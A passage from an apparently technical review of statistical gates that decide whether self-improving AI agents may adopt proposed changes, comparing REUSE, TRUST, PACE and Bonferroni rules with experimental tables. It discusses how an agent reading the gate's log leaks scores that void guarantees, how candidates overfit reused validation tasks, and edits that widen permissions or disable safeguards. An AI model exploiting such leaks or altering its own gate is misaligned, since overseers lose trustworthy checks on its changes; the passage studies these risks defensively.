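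The simplest gate accepted the best of the eight candidates whenever it beat the incumbent. Four others used the same rule for accepting a candidate but imitated the search strategies of SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and, in two versions called Elite and Niche-elite, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. The PACE-style gate used an ordinary paired test at the 5 percent level, without betting or early stopping, and the Bonferroni gate used the same test at 0.05/1,600. Gains are in percentage points, and false acceptances are totals over 30 runs:

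| Gate | Gain (2,000) | Accepted per run | False | Gain (10,000) | Accepted per run | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| SICA-style | 6.36 | 12.3 | 72 | 6.56 | 12.5 | 62 |
| DGM-style | 3.89 | 6.4 | 34 | 4.03 | 7.2 | 18 |
| Elite | 6.72 | 14.3 | 89 | 6.85 | 13.7 | 59 |
| Niche-elite | 6.46 | 12.3 | 71 | 6.37 | 12.4 | 44 |
| PACE-style | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
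| Bonferroni | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

The first and last rows make the most striking comparison. With 2,000 examples, picking the best of eight led to 75 false acceptances, almost a fifth of the total, and every one of the 30 runs had at least one. It still gained 7.04 points, while REUSE made no false acceptances and gained 7.02. False acceptances did little harm to the final result because each lowered accuracy only slightly and later rounds could make up for the loss. The worst change that best-of-8 accepted lowered accuracy by 0.89 points, and the final optimism gap for best-of-8 averaged 0.43 points. Someone who cares only about the final system would have had no reason to prefer REUSE in this experiment. The case for REUSE depends on settings where a bad change does harm while it is in use, or where no later round repairs it.

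As in Shawn's experiments, noise in the audit makes the count of false acceptances imprecise. If two versions differ on 10 percent of the audit examples, the standard error of a measured gain is about 0.14 points. This error hardly affects the count for REUSE with 2,000 examples, where the smallest accepted change gained 1.20 points.

The tie in average gain is also less exact than it looks. Four of the 30 REUSE runs with 2,000 examples gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, while no run of any other gate gained more than 7.44. Without those four, the REUSE average would be about 6.5 points, and ten further runs with the same settings averaged 6.38. The standard error of the difference from best-of-8 is 0.25 points, so the data are compatible with a true difference of half a point in either direction.

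With 2,000 examples, the search strategies with archives did not reduce the share of false acceptances, which was between 18 and 21 percent under all five score-based gates. The DGM-style search progressed slowly, probably because it often edited versions well behind the incumbent. This slow progress is weak evidence about the original system, which works on a far less regular problem.

REUSE also certified part of its improvement using only the evaluation set. The lower bounds for the accepted changes summed to an average of 0.92 points with 2,000 examples and 2.67 with 10,000. A single comparison between the final and starting systems, with its own error budget, certified more (3.10 and 5.33 points) because it subtracts one margin of error instead of one per accepted change. No certified gain exceeded the gain measured on the audit set.

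### Why REUSE did so much better than Bonferroni

REUSE's formula implies that it should accept fewer changes than the Bonferroni gate. If REUSE tested eight candidates in every round, its sign test would use a looser level than the Bonferroni gate's 0.05/1,600 only in the first six rounds, even if it had accepted nothing. Yet with 2,000 examples, REUSE accepted 97 changes in 30 runs, while the Bonferroni gate accepted 38 and had ten runs with no acceptances.

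The appendix of the study points to a difference in the search. Only REUSE screened its candidates on the development set before testing them. It kept a draft, apparently improving it over many rounds, and submitted it to the evaluation set only about four times per run. Only these submissions counted as rounds in the error budget. When development data select a single candidate, the formula also allows K = 1. The third submission after two acceptances then has a sign-test level of

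0.05 / (2 · 12 · 12) ≈ 0.00017

which is more than five times the Bonferroni level.

Drafts also make each tested change larger. Accepted changes gained an average of 2.2 points under REUSE and 0.5 points under best-of-8. The development set was ten times the size of the smaller evaluation set, and a gain of only about 0.4 points on it was enough to pass screening if 10 percent of outcomes differed. Small improvements could therefore accumulate in the draft until their combined gain was large enough to confirm on the evaluation set. The Ladder requires the same remedy when its step is larger than any single improvement.

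Sun and colleagues also ran a variant without this advantage. In every round, the proposer edited the incumbent directly and the gate tested the candidate with the best development accuracy. Over 30 runs, this variant accepted 30 changes with 2,000 examples, compared with Bonferroni's 38, and 100 changes with 10,000 examples, compared with Bonferroni's 194. So the large gap in the main results (7.02 points against 2.35) comes from the drafts, not from counting histories. A Bonferroni gate with the same drafts would have been a fairer comparison and might well have matched REUSE.

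None of the 232 acceptances under the Bonferroni gate was false, even though the proposer saw exact evaluation scores. The experiment therefore also does not show that adaptive reuse defeats a Bonferroni correction in practice.

The test on the evaluation set did matter when screening was poor. In another ten runs, Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and submitted any draft that looked even slightly better. REUSE rejected all nine submissions that showed no improvement on the audit set and accepted 47 others. When the system accepted every submission without a test, six of the acceptances were false.

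The choice of weights had little effect. Eleven ways of dividing the error, each run on ten seeds, led to 317 acceptances, none of them false. Average gains ranged from 6.4 to 7.2 points.

### Counting states or limiting capacity

Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization*, count reachable states in a similar way. Their system, VALVE, repairs software and records lessons in a memory bank. It tests each proposed update to the bank on the same 50 tasks and accepts it if the success rate rises by at least 2 percentage points. VALVE stores the accepted bank's score, so the stored score can only rise. A system that starts at 60 percent can therefore accept at most 0.40/0.02 = 20 updates, however long it runs.

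If the gate makes at most T decisions, the k-th accepted update is one of at most C(T, k) possible updates, because only the rounds in which updates are accepted can vary. Li and colleagues combine this count with a bound on random error. Their theorem limits how much each accepted update can lower the population score, whereas REUSE certifies that every accepted change is an improvement. With 50 tasks, the limit is loose. For 100 decisions, 95 percent confidence and the variance they assume for their evaluation set, an update that just clears the 2-point margin could lower the population score by up to about 12 points if it is the first accepted, and up to about 29 if it is the fifth.

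In practice, the gate did much better than this. Li and colleagues ran three language models on four code repositories, with about 1,000 tasks in each run and 100 separate tasks for the final evaluation. The average success rate rose from 63.9 to 78.9 percent with the gate and to 64.9 without it, and the gated version finished ahead in all 12 combinations of model and repository. On average, runs fell 1.5 points from their best score to their final one with the gate and 6.1 points without it.

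Another approach limits the capacity of the classifiers that the system can adopt. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, measure the capacity of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Polynomials of degree d in one variable have VC dimension d + 1. An agent that raises the degree whenever its fit improves will therefore fit all of 100 randomly labelled examples by the time it reaches degree 99, although its accuracy on new examples is 50 percent.

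They prove that a self-modifying learner is still guaranteed to learn from a finite sample, whatever the data distribution, if and only if a single limit bounds the capacity of every model family it can reach. Their gate therefore accepts a change only if it raises the score on independent validation data by a set margin and keeps the resulting family's capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of training data.

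Unlike counting decisions, capping the size of the whole family of reachable systems gives an error bound that covers every member at once, so it holds even if the proposer has seen all the scores. But the family has to be very small. With 2,000 tasks, an error of 5 points and 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound allow about 550 possible systems, which is fewer than an agent can reach by adding a single word to its prompt.

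### Logs, restarts and operators

The guarantee of REUSE depends on hiding every result except the gate's decisions. An agent that can read files may find the gate's log, which could show the scores or even the outcome of each task. On 2,000 tasks, a success rate can take 2,001 values, so each revealed score can multiply the number of possible histories by 2,001. If the gate counted ten leaked scores, the minimum gain in round 200 after three acceptances would rise from 6.3 to 10.8 points. Two versions that differ on 10 percent of tasks can be at most 10 points apart, so neither could beat the other by that much. If the gate doesn't count the leaked scores, the guarantee no longer holds. The certified total is computed from the same scores, so it must also stay hidden during the run.

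An operator who looks at the evaluation scores and then rewrites the proposer's instructions can also leak information, making later candidates depend on more than the decisions. Stopping the run after looking at the scores is safe, because the guarantee covers all rounds at once. *AgentEvolver* (2026), which describes agents that build and revise their own software, treats any feedback used for another revision as development evidence. It also acknowledges that one of its systems, Signal Foundry, had no enforced isolation of its final evaluation data.

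As with the Statistical Gödel Machine, restarting the program does not restore the error budget. Five runs with separate budgets of 5 percent allow a total error of up to 25 percent, even if no information passes between them. If the second run starts from a system or prompt that the first one produced, its starting point depends on the evaluation set, which breaks the assumption of independence. The developer can avoid this by carrying the count of rounds and acceptances over to the new run. After 200 rounds and three acceptances, the new run would begin with a minimum gain of 6.3 points instead of 2.7.

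Contamination can break the assumption of independence even before the first round, and no count of decisions corrects for that.

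## Limiting the share of accepted changes that do harm

REUSE and the Statistical Gödel Machine limit the chance of even one false acceptance in a run, which makes them reject many good changes when the evaluation set is small. TRUST (Trustworthy Recursive Updates with Statistical Testing), a gate by Gao and colleagues, instead limits the share of accepted changes that are bad. It lets through some bad changes to keep more good ones.

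### From false discoveries to false evolution

TRUST counts a change as bad only if it lowers the population score by at least a tolerance ε. Let R be the number of changes accepted in a run and F the number of those that are bad. The false evolution rate is

FER = E[ F / max(R, 1) ]

A run with no acceptances counts as zero. If ε is zero, this is the ordinary false discovery rate, with acceptances as the discoveries.

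The classic procedures for controlling the false discovery rate need all the test results at once, but a gate has to decide on each candidate as it arrives. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) introduced LORD, a rule for tests that arrive one at a time. It starts with an error budget, which each test reduces and each discovery partly restores. *A framework for Multi-A(rmed)/B(andit) testing with online FDR control* (2017) addresses a problem similar to a gate's, in which a long series of experiments each compare new versions of a product with the current one. Feng and colleagues also adapted such budgets to medical software.

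LORD's guarantee assumes independent tests, but a self-improving system builds each candidate from earlier results. TRUST therefore uses a version of e-LORD, a rule that Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) introduced in *e-GAI*. It requires only that each test be valid given everything that happened before, and it never replenishes its budget.

### Three rounds of the budget

By default, TRUST divides its remaining budget equally among the remaining rounds:

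level = (budget left / rounds left) × (earlier acceptances + 1)

cost = level / (earlier acceptances + 1)

As in PACE, the gate collects evidence task by task and accepts the candidate once the evidence reaches 1/level. With a budget of 0.30 and 30 rounds, a run that accepts its first two candidates goes as follows:

| Round | Budget left | Earlier acceptances | Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
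| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 2 | 3% | 33 |

Each round uses up 0.01 of the error allowance, whatever the outcome. If the gate had rejected the first two candidates, the level in round 3 would still be 0.01.

The looser levels are safe because each bad change adds less to the harmful share when more changes have been accepted. A bad change accepted in round 3 here is one of at least three acceptances, so it adds at most 1/3 to the final share. Its chance of passing is at most 3 percent, so it adds at most 0.01 in expectation, which is the amount allotted to that round. The amounts allotted to all rounds total at most 0.30, so the false evolution rate is also at most 0.30.

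TRUST also lets a language model adjust the spending before each test, an idea Gao and colleagues take from *Contextual Online False Discovery Rate Control* (2019). If the model doubled the spending in round 3, the level would be 6 percent, and the other 27 rounds would have to share 0.26. Poor advice can waste budget, but the guarantee still holds because TRUST fixes the level before the test. Gao and colleagues removed this feature in only one setting, where the final score dropped from 44.9 to 43.8 percent, which is within the noise of five runs.

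The rule's weakness is that it is loosest late in a run, when real improvements are often rare. After nine acceptances, the level is 10 percent, so a bad candidate has up to a one-in-ten chance of passing. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem with earned budgets, called "piggybacking", in which past successes make room for a string of bad decisions. It proposes an error rate that gives recent decisions more weight.

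### A tolerated loss of 10 points

The tolerance affects the test as well as the definition of a bad change. Let D be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on a task, and rescale it to Y = (1 + D)/2. On a pass-or-fail task, Y is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. With the default tolerance of 10 points, a barely unacceptable candidate has an average Y of 0.45, and the evidence changes with each task by the factor

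1 + η · (Y − 0.45)/0.45

where η is the stake. TRUST averages the evidence from four stakes between 0.10 and 0.75.

A tie now counts in the candidate's favour, since 0.5 is more than 0.45. In round 1, five wins and 35 ties are enough to pass. With no tolerance, ties would count for nothing, and the candidate would need 11 wins without a loss. An ablation by Gao and colleagues shows how much depends on this setting. It used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

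| Tolerance | Gain on test tasks | Share of acceptances that did not improve the test score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.0 points | no acceptances |
| 5 points | 4.9 points | 0% |
| 10 points | 11.6 points | 10% |
| 15 points | 11.6 points | 58% |

Without a tolerated loss, the gate accepted no changes in five runs. Limiting the share of accepted changes that do harm, rather than the chance of accepting any harmful change, was therefore not enough to let good changes through here.

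The default settings keep the expected share of accepted changes that lose 10 points or more at or below 30 percent. This guarantee is weak because smaller losses are tolerated and can accumulate, as in bio-creep. If ten changes each lost 9 points, none would count as harmful. The share also doesn't measure the size of gains and losses. If seven accepted changes gain 2 points each and three lose 15 each, the share is 30 percent, but the system ends up 31 points worse.

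### A correction for reused tasks

In the experiments, TRUST drew up to 40 tasks per round from a fixed pool of 200 and returned them afterwards. By the start of round 11, an average of 89 percent of the pool has been in use at least once. The proposer receives feedback on these tasks, so candidates may do better on them than on new ones. TRUST allows for this by raising the boundary of 0.45 to

0.45 + β × (probability that the next task has appeared in an earlier round)

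The default β is 0.01, which corresponds to 2 points of score difference because rescaling halves all differences. The test therefore remains valid even if a candidate that is truly 10 points worse looks only 8 points worse on reused tasks.

The proof assumes that reuse bias stays within this allowance, but TRUST does not enforce this. One kind of edit in the experiments stored up to three past cases in the agent's memory. In round 2, only 40 tasks have appeared before, so if such an edit turned three of them from failures into successes, it would raise the score on reused tasks by 7.5 points, well above the allowance. REUSE needs no such assumption because it reveals only its decisions to the proposer.

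A stress test by Gao and colleagues shows how large the bias can become. A greedy gate used the same 20 HotpotQA questions both to propose and to judge changes. After ten rounds, the average score on those questions had risen by 24.4 points. The test score rose by 5.1 points in the first round but ended 2.2 points below where it started. The gap between the two scores grew by an average of 2.7 points per round.

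One accepted edit stored a question about a Lady Gaga album together with its answer. A test question about a South Korean group triggered this memory because both questions contained the word "album". The memory changed which paragraphs the agent read, and the agent no longer read one it needed. On the whole test set, the edit made 13 answers worse and none better.

A larger β gives more protection but blocks more improvements. In the ablation, raising β from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the gain from 11.6 to 2.8 points. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for finding the right value from data.

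### Five gates on 200 validation examples

The main experiments used HotpotQA, DROP (reading comprehension that often requires arithmetic) and APPS (programming problems), each with two models. Every gate ran for 30 rounds with five random seeds, and the results were measured on 300 separate tasks. Each candidate made one change to the agent's reasoning instructions, memory, workflow or choice of context. The starting agents had planted weaknesses. For example, the HotpotQA agent's instructions told it to answer with the first title in the context.

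Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with a greedy gate, PACE and two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine, based on Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds. Average gains in percentage points were:

| Benchmark and model | Greedy | PACE | Hoeffding | Bernstein | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 7.9 | 10.2 | 0 | 0 | 11.6 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20.7 | 26.4 | 5.8 | 0 | 27.7 |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 36.2 | 29.7 | 0 | 0 | 31.5 |
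| DROP, Qwen | 15.2 | 13.2 | 0 | 0 | 17.2 |
| APPS, DeepSeek | 33.9 | 28.7 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| APPS, Qwen | 28.0 | 26.2 | 10.8 | 0 | 26.5 |
| Mean | 23.64 | 22.40 | 2.77 | 0 | 24.84 |

On average, 45.59 percent of the changes accepted by the greedy gate did not improve the test score, compared with 2.78 percent for TRUST and 1.1 percent for PACE. However, PACE gained less than TRUST in all six settings. TRUST accepted about 14 percent of the candidates that improved the test score, compared with 8 percent for PACE and 51 percent for the greedy gate.

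The greedy gate's scores rose fastest at first but later lost part of their gains, so TRUST overtook it on average. On APPS with DeepSeek, the largest drop from an earlier peak in each greedy run averaged 8.5 points. In one of these runs, the greedy gate accepted a new rule for when the agent should stop checking its program. Four of the 40 validation scores improved and two got worse, for an average gain of 4 points, but the test score fell from 75.1 to 67.0 percent. This change would not count as bad under TRUST's guarantee either, because the drop was less than 10 points.

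The greedy gate still gained the most in two settings, by 4.8 points on DROP with DeepSeek and 1.5 on APPS with Qwen. TRUST's overall lead of 1.2 points is only about 1.3 standard errors, if we treat the runs as independent. The evidence that TRUST avoids losses along the way is much stronger than the evidence that it produces a better final agent.

These results also provide little evidence about the formal guarantee. The reported drops and their standard errors imply that in four of the six settings, no change accepted by the greedy gate lowered the score on the test tasks by 10 points or more. In a fifth, at most one run can have contained such a change. The greedy gate would therefore have met the 30 percent limit in at least five settings. TRUST's error rates are low because its test is stricter in practice than the guarantee requires.

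### Why the run-level tests rejected almost everything

The Bernstein version never accepted a change, and the Hoeffding version accepted three in 30 runs. Gao and colleagues conclude that controlling the chance of any error across rounds is conservative in practice. But they allowed these gates a generous 50 percent chance of a false acceptance per run, which permitted a level of 12.5 percent in the first round, compared with TRUST's default of 1 percent.

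The bound was the main obstacle. On 40 tasks, Hoeffding's inequality requires a measured gain of 32 points at the first round's level and 52 points at the last. Even a single test at the 5 percent level, with no correction for repetition, would require 39 points. The run-level gates also had no tolerance for losses. A fairer comparison would give an any-error gate the same evidence, 10-point tolerance and budget of 0.30 as TRUST. Dividing that budget equally over 30 rounds gives each round a level of 1 percent, which is also TRUST's default until the first acceptance, so the two rules would differ only after that.

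The planted weaknesses also limit what we can conclude from the comparison. The averages and standard errors imply that each of the Hoeffding gate's three acceptances came in a different run and raised the score by about 27 to 29 points. TRUST gained as much over 30 rounds in the same settings, so a single repair can account for nearly all of its improvement. A run with many small improvements would better test whether it helps to limit the share of accepted changes that do harm.

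### Which changes suit which standard

Limiting the share of harmful changes among those accepted makes sense when a run accepts many changes and mistakes are small and easy to undo. This is often true of changes to prompt wording, retrieval settings or stored examples.

A single mistaken acceptance can do lasting harm, for example when the edit widens an agent's permissions, deletes data or alters the gate itself. Nineteen good acceptances do not make up for one that disables the safeguards. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) gives clinical trials as a case for controlling the chance of any error, because a false positive can put patients at risk. The same standard suits runs with very few acceptances. If each run accepts only one change, a 30 percent limit on the share of bad changes allows three runs in ten to end with a bad one.

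The REUSE experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that, with enough data, controlling the chance of any error need not reduce the final gain. A system could use both standards, with a share-based error budget for reversible edits and a separate any-error budget for changes to permissions, training or deployment. The gate would have to assign each candidate to a category before testing it, and the proposer must not be able to change that assignment.
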